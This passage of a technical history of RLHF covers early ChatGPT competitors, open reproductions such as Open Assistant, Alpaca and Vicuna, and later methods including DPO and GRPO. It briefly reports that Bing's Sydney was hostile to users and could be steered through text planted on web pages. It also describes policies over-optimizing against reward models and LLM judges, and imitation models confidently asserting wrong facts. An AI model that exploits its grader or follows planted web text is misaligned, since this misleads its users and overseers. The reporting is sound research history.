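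Schulman's estimate assumes GPT-3.5 as the base model, which finished training in early 2022. It therefore makes it plausible that a similar chatbot could have launched earlier in 2022, but not in 2020 or 2021. The obstacle in those years may have been the base model rather than the training method.

In February 2023, Oliver thought Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, offered a natural experiment. It had behaved aggressively toward users, and another writer had guessed that Microsoft had trained it on conversations without RLHF. If that was right, Oliver argued, a company could sell a chatbot trained with RLHF but not one trained only by imitation. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

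The case is weakened by its reliance on a guess about how Sydney was trained. One commenter replied that Microsoft might simply have trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had used RLHF. Users could also influence Sydney by planting text on web pages for it to find. Schulman remembered "unhinged" outputs from the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which came from OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort. If those versions had been through reinforcement learning, that training was not enough to prevent such behavior.

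Still, another commenter took the episode to suggest that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly while doing more to prevent its worst ones. Someone who picks the best of five answers would hardly notice the bad ones, but a large company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot might care mostly about them. Comparisons of average quality, including Christiano's, would miss this effect.

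### How much time did it cost?

Oliver estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. He guessed that total investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. A third commenter thought the totals were far too high, and calculated that a large technology company investing $50 billion in a year would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI.

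Christiano first objected that if every important event received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total investment. OpenAI's existence, the design of modern language models and Google's early decisions all mattered too. The objection is weaker than it sounds. If a company needed both of its founders, each can truthfully say that it would not exist without them. And when causes are independent, their combined effect is estimated by adding the squares of the individual effects and taking the square root. A hundred such causes that each move investment by $10 billion would together produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

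Their disagreement narrowed once Christiano understood how broadly Oliver was defining investment. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment by 2% to 5%, and estimated that without the release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Oliver estimated a delay closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful AI and thought that Google and Microsoft might start a race. If half of that effect is due to RLHF, his estimate implies that RLHF sped up powerful AI by about 4 to 8 weeks.

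In a footnote he added long afterward, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His guess covers only his own contribution, so it does not conflict with a larger estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. All of these numbers are guesses, and neither man claimed they were more than that.

A difference of a few weeks could still matter if it changed who joined the race. Oliver was most worried about the number of companies entering the field, and thought regulation would be harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI. Another commenter thought regulation might be easier, because sudden progress would alarm the public and large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT did alert regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years.

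Christiano's strongest defense on timing is that RLHF was developed before it had much commercial value. Safety researchers could use it from 2017, and companies would have developed it anyway by the time they needed it. But he admits that the head start helped less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in model size. Most of the follow-up research began to work only with models more capable than GPT-3. He says the most compelling argument against the value of his work is that safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models.

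Christiano was confident that Schulman would eventually have developed RLHF without him, since Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. Oliver replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. He wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's circle. DeepMind does not qualify, because Irving worked on both GopherCite and Sparrow there after leaving OpenAI. The MIT researchers who trained chatbots on users' reactions in 2019 were independent, but their method made the bots worse. Other groups built RLHF libraries in 2022, after OpenAI had published its method. None of this shows that companies with a capable base model and customers who complained about its answers would have failed to find the method.

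OpenAI could test the claim about imitation by training three versions of GPT-3.5 on the same conversations, one with a single round of supervised fine-tuning, one with several rounds using edited outputs, and one with PPO. It could then give each version to a comparable group of users and measure how many came back and how often hostile users got it to produce something embarrassing. If the single-round version did nearly as well as the others on both measures, Christiano would be right that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. The effect on the race is harder to test, since it depends on what Google, Microsoft and their investors would have done if the first popular chatbot had arrived with GPT-4 in March 2023. Their internal plans from before November 30 would be the best evidence.

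## Open copies of ChatGPT, December 2022 to mid-2023

ChatGPT gave open-source developers a clear target. Early on, Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, predicted "10 open reproductions of ChatGPT" within six months, according to FOSSlife's *Open Source Implementations of ChatGPT Training Algorithm Released*. By the spring of 2023 there were many open chatbots, but most of their developers had skipped reinforcement learning, and many had trained their models on text generated by OpenAI's models.

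### Code without a model

On December 9, 2022, nine days after ChatGPT launched, the independent developer Phil Wang created a repository called PaLM-rlhf-pytorch, which he described as "Basically ChatGPT but with PaLM". PaLM was a language model that Google had described in a paper that year but not released. Wang wrote code for PaLM's architecture, a reward model and PPO training. He supplied no weights or human feedback, so users first had to train their own base model.

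"There is no trained model," Wang wrote in the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. "This is just the ship and overall map." He thought training one would still take millions of dollars' worth of computing and data. His examples ran on random numbers instead of text. In 2025, his to-do list still included trying the system with a ready-made sentiment classifier as the reward, roughly where TRL had started in 2020. The repository gave people a readable version of the method, but it didn't show that anyone outside OpenAI could reproduce the result.

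That December, Hugging Face published *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an article it wrote with CarperAI. The article explained the three steps to a general audience and came with no new code, data or weights. Lambert, who worked on it, said on Interconnects in 2024 that CarperAI's Castricato had provided most of the information. Few people outside the large companies had practical experience with RLHF at the time.

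### Open Assistant's volunteers

Human feedback was harder to get than code. Wang advised anyone who wanted to replicate ChatGPT in the open to join LAION, a nonprofit whose image collections had helped train Stable Diffusion. For its Open Assistant project, LAION asked volunteers to write both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant. More than 13,500 people took part, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presented the results in April.

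The conversations form trees, each starting from one opening prompt. Several volunteers may answer the prompt as the assistant, others then reply to those answers as the user, and so on. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is a valid conversation, so a tree of 12 messages can contain several.

Volunteers did one small task at a time, so nothing was lost if somebody wrote a single message and left. They could write an opening prompt, reply as the user or the assistant, label a message or rank several replies. Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the organizers held a lottery to choose which to continue. Replying as the assistant often required research, so it earned more points on the public leaderboards, and replies that other volunteers ranked highly earned extra points. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the contributors with the most complaints and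 negative labels.

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the organizers merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, it counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the results one by one, strongest first, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose most volunteers prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, but a smaller majority prefers C to A. The method drops the last result and ranks the replies A, B, C. This consistent order suits a reward model, which has to place all replies on a single scale. The merged rankings also draw on more opinions than OpenAI's data for InstructGPT, where usually only one person judged each comparison.

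The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mainly English and Spanish, and 461,292 quality ratings. The messages form 66,497 conversation trees, but about 52,000 of these are single prompts that nobody had answered yet. Only 10,968 trees were complete, with 92,365 messages in total. Even so, the dataset's 69,614 assistant replies far outnumber the answers people wrote for InstructGPT.

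A small group of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the messages. The organizers surveyed 226 contributors through the project's chat server, and 201 of them were men. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data reflects the values and interests of its most active contributors, much as OpenAI's researchers had warned about their own labelers.

The team used the data to fine-tune LLaMA and Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model with a permissive license. It released the code, the data and the weights. In an online study, people made 7,042 comparisons between the Pythia version's answers and those of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI offered developers as ChatGPT. Excluding ties, they preferred Open Assistant 48.3% of the time. The stated margin of error of 1.28 points is probably too small, because it treats the comparisons as independent when they came from 348 submissions of about 20 each.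 The result also depends on whether people could tell a correct answer from one that only looked correct, which later research examined.

The Open Assistant team trained all the assistants in the April release with supervised fine-tuning. It was still working on an RLHF version of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, which it expected to be significantly better. A revised version of the paper compared the two methods and found that RLHF did not improve results uniformly. The dataset's design may partly explain this. OpenAI and Anthropic had people compare outputs from the models they were training, while Open Assistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. A reward model trained on those rankings then had to score text generated by the model being trained, which was a different kind of text.

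### Alpaca and Vicuna

By the time Open Assistant published its data, a cheaper approach had overtaken it. Meta's LLaMA, introduced in February, gave researchers a strong base model, and OpenAI's models could write the training examples. On March 13, a Stanford team presented Alpaca, a model made this way without reinforcement learning (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023).

The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. It showed some of these to text-davinci-003 and had it produce more, until there were 52,000, at a cost of less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, using PPO, so the team could train Alpaca on an RLHF model's outputs without paying to run RLHF itself.

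Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result, but acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers contained made-up facts more often than those of the model it had copied. One answer, for instance, gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which had lost that status decades earlier.

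Stanford released the code and data but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. LLaMA's license ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms banned using its outputs to develop competing models. The team later closed its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

Alpaca arrived while hobbyists were already making LLaMA easier to run. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists the events of three days in March, when people got the smallest LLaMA working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer. In the LessWrong discussion *Alpaca*, one commenter quoted the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought few people realized "what a big deal" it was to retrain a model so cheaply on another model's outputs.

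Vicuna followed on March 30 from LMSYS, a group of students and professors at Berkeley and other universities. They collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Training took a day and cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced that the model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though a footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team released the code and weights but not the conversations.

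The 90% figure came from scores given by GPT-4. The team had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, such as role-play and mathematics, and chose ten from each. GPT-4 then compared answers in pairs, scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions.

Other results from the same test show that such a percentage is a poor measure of quality. The original LLaMA, with no training as an assistant, scored 513 against Vicuna's 694, or 74% as much, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than nine questions in ten. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which chatbot GPT-4 was comparing it with.

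A more careful study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that strong models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. This makes GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for human raters, but it would share their mistakes. *JudgeBench* (2024) later tested judges on difficult pairs of answers in which one was objectively correct. A judge based on GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, chose correctly about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

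### Reinforcement learning on LLaMA

Some groups did try the full recipe on LLaMA. In late March, the developers of the training software Colossal-AI presented ColossalChat, which came with code for all three steps and a dataset of instructions in English and Chinese. In April, Hugging Face published StackLLaMA, a worked example that used TRL to train the smallest LLaMA on answers from Stack Exchange, with users' votes as the preferences. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat the same month, as code for training other people's models. According to *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), it reproduced the InstructGPT pipeline and could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also combined training and text generation in one system, which CarperAI had found difficult to do efficiently.

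Stability AI announced StableVicuna on April 28, according to *オープンソースのチャットAI「StableVicuna」がリリース* (2023), an article on GameMakers, a Japanese site for game developers. The company called it the "first large-scale open source chatbot" trained with RLHF. The European Open Source AI Index credits the model to CarperAI, whose trlX library the team used to train it.

StableVicuna started from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, so it had already learned from ChatGPT's conversations before its own training began. Stability AI lists the data for the next two steps:

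| Step | Dataset | Size | Who wrote or judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Open Assistant | 161,443 messages | Volunteers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT4All | 437,605 prompts and answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Alpaca | 52,000 instructions and answers | text-davinci-003 |
| Reward model | Open Assistant | 7,213 comparisons | Volunteers |
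| Reward model | hh-rlhf | 160,800 comparisons | Anthropic's workers |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 348,718 comparisons | Online readers, collectively |

In the fine-tuning datasets, about seven in eight answers came from OpenAI's models. In the preference datasets, two thirds of the comparisons came from a Stanford collection that covers subjects from cooking to philosophy, and just over 1% came from Open Assistant. So the reward model was trained mostly on judgments of text that neither Vicuna nor StableVicuna had generated. The team then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on the reward model.

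The StableVicuna announcement included sample conversations and benchmark scores for several open chatbots of similar size. Comparing StableVicuna with Vicuna does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because StableVicuna also went through another round of supervised fine-tuning on much more data.

Because of Meta's license, Stability AI published only the difference between each of StableVicuna's weights and the corresponding weight in LLaMA. Users had to apply to Meta for the original weights and add the two sets together with a script. This kept Stability AI from distributing Meta's model, but people could not freely obtain or use the "open source" chatbot.

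The projects compare as follows:

| Project | Date | Main release | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-rlhf-pytorch | December 2022 | Code | Code for PPO, but no trained model |
| Hugging Face's explainer | December 2022 | An article | None |
| Alpaca | March 2023 | Code and data | No |
| ColossalChat | March 2023 | Code and data | Yes |
| Vicuna | March 2023 | Code and weights | No |
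| StackLLaMA | April 2023 | Code, data and weights | Yes |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | April 2023 | Code | Yes, for users' own models |
| Open Assistant | April 2023 | Code, data and weights | Not in the April models |
| StableVicuna | April 2023 | Weights, as differences from LLaMA | Yes |

### Style without the knowledge

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether training on ChatGPT's outputs brought a model close to ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from ShareGPT. The results impressed them at first, and crowdworkers rated about 70% of their best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

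Tests with right and wrong answers gave a different picture. The researchers measured general knowledge, programming and factual recall, and the imitation data improved none of them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, these were the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
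| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Broad imitation made both models worse at recalling facts. Narrow imitation worked much better, and with 6,000 examples in the style of the test, the larger model closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. Copying one skill is therefore feasible, but copying everything ChatGPT can do would take an enormous and varied dataset.

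The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT, asked again, gave another list 83% of the time. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the researchers asked how actor-critic methods, which use a value function as PPO does, improve on the older REINFORCE algorithm. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave a confident overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. It claimed, for example, that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the basic algorithm has no critic.

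Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as theirs. This weakens the evidence for Vicuna's 90% and for Open Assistant's near-tie with ChatGPT. The finding about imitation does not apply directly to Open Assistant, which learned from people rather than from ChatGPT, but its raters could have been misled in the same way.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Imitating a better-informed model can do harm, because the imitating model learns to state facts it doesn't know. OpenAI had described the same problem with human-written answers. Using a larger base model raised scores steadily, while adding imitation data did not. The researchers therefore advised the open-source community to build better base models.

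The case against imitation has limits. The imitation models became less toxic because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does, and they followed instructions much better than LLaMA. A group with a strong base model could use ChatGPT's outputs instead of expensive human-written examples. Some of the benchmark losses may also have come from training on chatty answers when the tests required short ones. The researchers used only supervised learning and did not test what reinforcement learning would have added.

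### What PPO added

Another paper from May took up that question. In Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, the Stanford group behind Alpaca compared PPO with simpler methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. All the methods started from the same model, fine-tuned on 10,000 Alpaca examples, and learned from 10,000 comparisons by crowdworkers. People then judged each model's answers against those of text-davinci-003:

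| Method | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| LLaMA with no further training | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuning again on the preferred answers only | 37.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on answers picked by the reward model) | 45.7% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by the reward model | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, though using all 52,000 Alpaca examples instead of 10,000 didn't help further. PPO added almost 11 percentage points. Its lead over best-of-n selection is less certain because each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, but PPO needed only one answer per question, compared with 1,024 for best-of-n.

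The second row is relevant to the earlier argument about whether OpenAI needed reinforcement learning. Dubois and colleagues modeled this method on FeedME, which OpenAI had used for text-davinci-002, and the resulting model was no better than the one they started from. OpenAI's version used more detailed feedback, so the experiment does not reproduce it exactly, but it suggests that the reward model contributed something that training on the preferred responses did not.

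PPO's gain came partly from longer answers. The supervised model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 selection raised this to 570, and PPO made them longer still. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the supervised model named them in one sentence, while the PPO model explained each in turn. Crowdworkers preferred longer answers in general. They slightly favored the small PPO model over ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while the PPO model won 44%.

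The researchers mainly wanted to make such experiments cheaper by replacing crowdworkers with language models. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did. But GPT-4 was too consistent, so when the researchers trained on its judgments, over-optimization disappeared and best-of-1,024 selection looked much better than PPO. To reproduce what happened with people, they had to use 13 simulated judges with different models and prompts, and reverse a quarter of the judges' choices at random. Win rates then rose and later fell as training continued, as they had with human feedback, and the ranking of the methods closely matched the human results.

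Simulated feedback cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the price of human feedback. But by May 2023, a university group could afford RLHF on a small model even with human feedback. The human comparisons used for training cost $3,000, each human evaluation of a finished model cost another $242, and most of the training runs took less than two hours on eight A100s. The difficulty of making PPO work had held others back more than the cost had.

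### Who won?

The answer depends on what a project had to be first to do:

| First to | Who | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Publish RLHF code for language models | OpenAI, 2019 | Built for GPT-2 |
| Publish weights of a language model trained with RLHF | OpenAI, 2020 | It only wrote summaries |
| Publish RLHF code for models with billions of parameters | CarperAI, October 2022 | A plausible claim, but larger models needed later versions |
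| Announce an open counterpart to InstructGPT | CarperAI and partners, October 2022 | They probably did not finish it as planned |
| Release a large general chatbot trained with RLHF | Stability AI and CarperAI, April 2023 | Depends on "large", and required Meta's weights |

Calling StableVicuna the first large open chatbot of its kind is defensible. StackLLaMA had come out a few weeks earlier, but it was smaller, with 7 billion parameters, and was a tutorial model for answering questions. StableVicuna was still much less ambitious than the model CarperAI had announced six months before, which was to have its own new base model and human feedback collected for it.

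Wang's repository was an early response to ChatGPT, but code for RLHF had been public for years by then. Alpaca and Vicuna were faster and cheaper to build than other open copies, and they showed how well a good base model could perform after training on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had done the reinforcement learning behind those answers, so neither model was an open version of RLHF.

By mid-2023, nobody had released a full open counterpart to InstructGPT, with a freely usable base model, human data that anyone could inspect, and reinforcement learning that demonstrably improved the result. Open Assistant's Pythia model met the first two conditions but didn't use reinforcement learning. StableVicuna used reinforcement learning, but its base model was restricted and its training data was mostly text from OpenAI's models. The open groups also depended on Meta for their best base model,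 and in July Meta released its own RLHF-trained assistant, Llama 2-Chat.

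## What later assistants kept from the early work, 2023 to 2026

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, followed the 2022 recipe closely on a much larger budget. Many later developers changed the recipe more. Some replaced PPO, and some stopped using reward models and human judges for tasks where a program can check the answer. Supervised fine-tuning remained common, as did the idea of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

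### Llama 2-Chat and its million comparisons

Meta's researchers first fine-tuned their base model on 27,540 examples from paid annotators. They set aside millions of examples from other datasets, many of which they found lacking in variety or quality. They then compared 180 of the annotators' answers with answers from the fine-tuned model. The model's answers were often as good, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives this as a reason to put more effort into having annotators compare answers.

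Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two replies and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected comparisons weekly, as Anthropic had, so that its reward models kept up with the policy. It ended up with 1,418,091 of them, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had published. To make use of the four-point scale, the researchers added a margin m to the usual loss:

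loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

The margin is larger for pairs that differ more. If the preferred reply scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the usual loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 would raise the loss to 0.69, so training would push the scores further apart.

Anthropic had trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, while Meta trained a separate model for each. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model on 64.5% of its safety comparisons. When annotators had marked one reply as significantly better, agreement rose to 80.7% and 94.3%. When they saw almost no difference, each model agreed with them about 55% of the time. Much of the apparent error therefore came from pairs on which annotators had no strong preference.

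Until the fourth of its five RLHF versions, Meta used only rejection sampling, training the model to imitate the answers its reward model scored highest. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model. Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through the sampling, and the smaller models trained on its answers. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

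### DPO: the same goal without reinforcement learning

Few groups could afford Meta's approach. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons with no reward model, value function or rollouts. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the penalized reward that PPO maximizes:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

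The policy with the highest possible average of this quantity has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one output's reward is β higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The formula isn't practical for writing text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

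r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the ordinary reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_preferred|x) / π_ref(y_preferred|x) ) − β log( π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x) ) )

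The policy now acts as its own reward model. It starts training identical to the reference model, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred output 148 times as likely as it was and the rejected one 1/148 as likely. The log-ratios are 5 and −5, and their difference times β is 1.0. This gives a loss of 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the preferred output one point higher.

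Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Using OpenAI's summary comparisons, they found that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue test is weaker evidence about PPO because the PPO model they tried, from CarperAI's trlX examples, may have been poor. They could not find a prompt or setting that made it better than a base model with 2.8 billion parameters.

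### How Zephyr made DPO popular

DPO did not catch on immediately. Lambert said on Interconnects in 2024 that a fine-tuning method tends to spread once a popular model has used it, and that this took a few months with DPO. One such model was Zephyr, which Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained at Hugging Face from Mistral 7B, an open base model.

Zephyr was trained without human labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues for supervised fine-tuning. For the comparisons, the team used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and GPT-4's ratings of them. The team took the top-rated answer as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. Training used the TRL library and typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

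On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 6.86. Llama 2-Chat scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, which uses single questions. GPT-4 graded both tests as well as the training data, so Zephyr had an advantage if it learned to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4 rated highly. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and programming, and the team had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. Supervised fine-tuning was still essential, because the base model learned almost nothing from the comparisons when the team applied DPO to it directly.

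DPO also suited people with little hardware. Castricato, who had led CarperAI, pointed out on Interconnects that developers can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance, so DPO needs about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. He thought PPO made no sense for individual hobbyists. When he used PPO himself, he launched perhaps 300 runs, stopped 99% of them early and kept the three that looked promising.

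### What it took to reproduce PPO

Teams with enough hardware still had to work from published descriptions of PPO that left out a lot. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, partly because short summaries are easier to judge than an assistant's answers. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, lists 25 details, many of which they worked out from OpenAI's old code and the behavior of its released model.

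The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the special marker that ends a text, so a summary without that marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a score of −1 and suspected OpenAI had done the same. Many programmers also use the end marker to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so it ignores the real end marker too, and the model never learns to stop.

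Developers also have to disable dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update, and dropout changes these probabilities even without an update. The researchers also found that OpenAI's paper and code set the reward model's initial weights differently, and they followed the code.

With these details, they trained models of three sizes, using one learning rate throughout and four random starts for each size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized, earning more reward than the others but producing summaries that ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries less than 20% of the time.

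Huang and colleagues call their work the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improved with model size. CarperAI's researchers had published a replication on the same data three months earlier, so the claim to be first depends on the work's focus on model size and its level of detail.

In the same study, DPO policies used as reward models predicted people's choices in new comparisons less accurately than ordinary reward models did, at all three sizes. The two methods have the same ideal solution in theory, but training may not reach it equally well. An ordinary reward model can represent a strong preference by changing one number, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

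### Checkable rewards

DPO removed the loop in which the policy generates rollouts and learns from their scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) kept the loop but replaced the reward model with a program that scores each rollout, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces the shift to Tülu 3, the assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

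Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO without a value function. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

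Much of PPO remains. The objective in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still limits how far a token's probability can move in one batch and subtracts a KL penalty. But the penalty has become optional. The training runs in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) set it to zero and rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy close to text that the reward model could score reliably. A program that compares two numbers works equally well on any text, so the penalty is probably less necessary when such a program determines the reward.

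This is also why some developers prefer checkable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its model's reinforcement learning had an answer a program could check, so the developers did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

Most requests to an assistant have no such check, so developers can have a language model grade the answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans this way, notes that the judge has to run several times for each rollout and that the policy can exploit whatever the judge misses. Over-optimization therefore comes back when an imperfect model gives the scores.

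The table compares the three methods. The memory figures use the byte counts from the first section and an assumed size of 7 billion parameters for every model.

| | PPO in 2022 | DPO | GRPO with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | People | People or a model | A program |
| Reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Value function | Yes | No | No |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes, or its stored probabilities | Optional |
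| New rollouts during training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory | 280 GB | 126 to 140 GB | 126 to 140 GB |

### How developers combine the methods now

By 2026, many developers used several of these methods in sequence. Lambert describes modern post-training as supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. In his account, preference training mostly shapes style and hard-to-measure qualities of an answer, while RLVR improves performance where a program can check the result.

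The clearest evidence comes from open models whose developers publish a version after each stage. Most of the sequences below come from *Represented but misread* (2026):

| Model | Training after the base model |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
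| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
| Mellum 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR |

Supervised fine-tuning datasets have become much larger. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2 trained on 939,344 prompts at this stage, more than 70 times as many as InstructGPT. OLMo 3 RL-Zero skips the stage, but it is a research model rather than a general assistant.

Base models have changed too. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that adding instructions and worked reasoning to the later part of pretraining raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7. Such a model has already been trained on many examples of an assistant at work, so it is harder than it was with GPT-3 to tell how much the stages after pretraining contribute.

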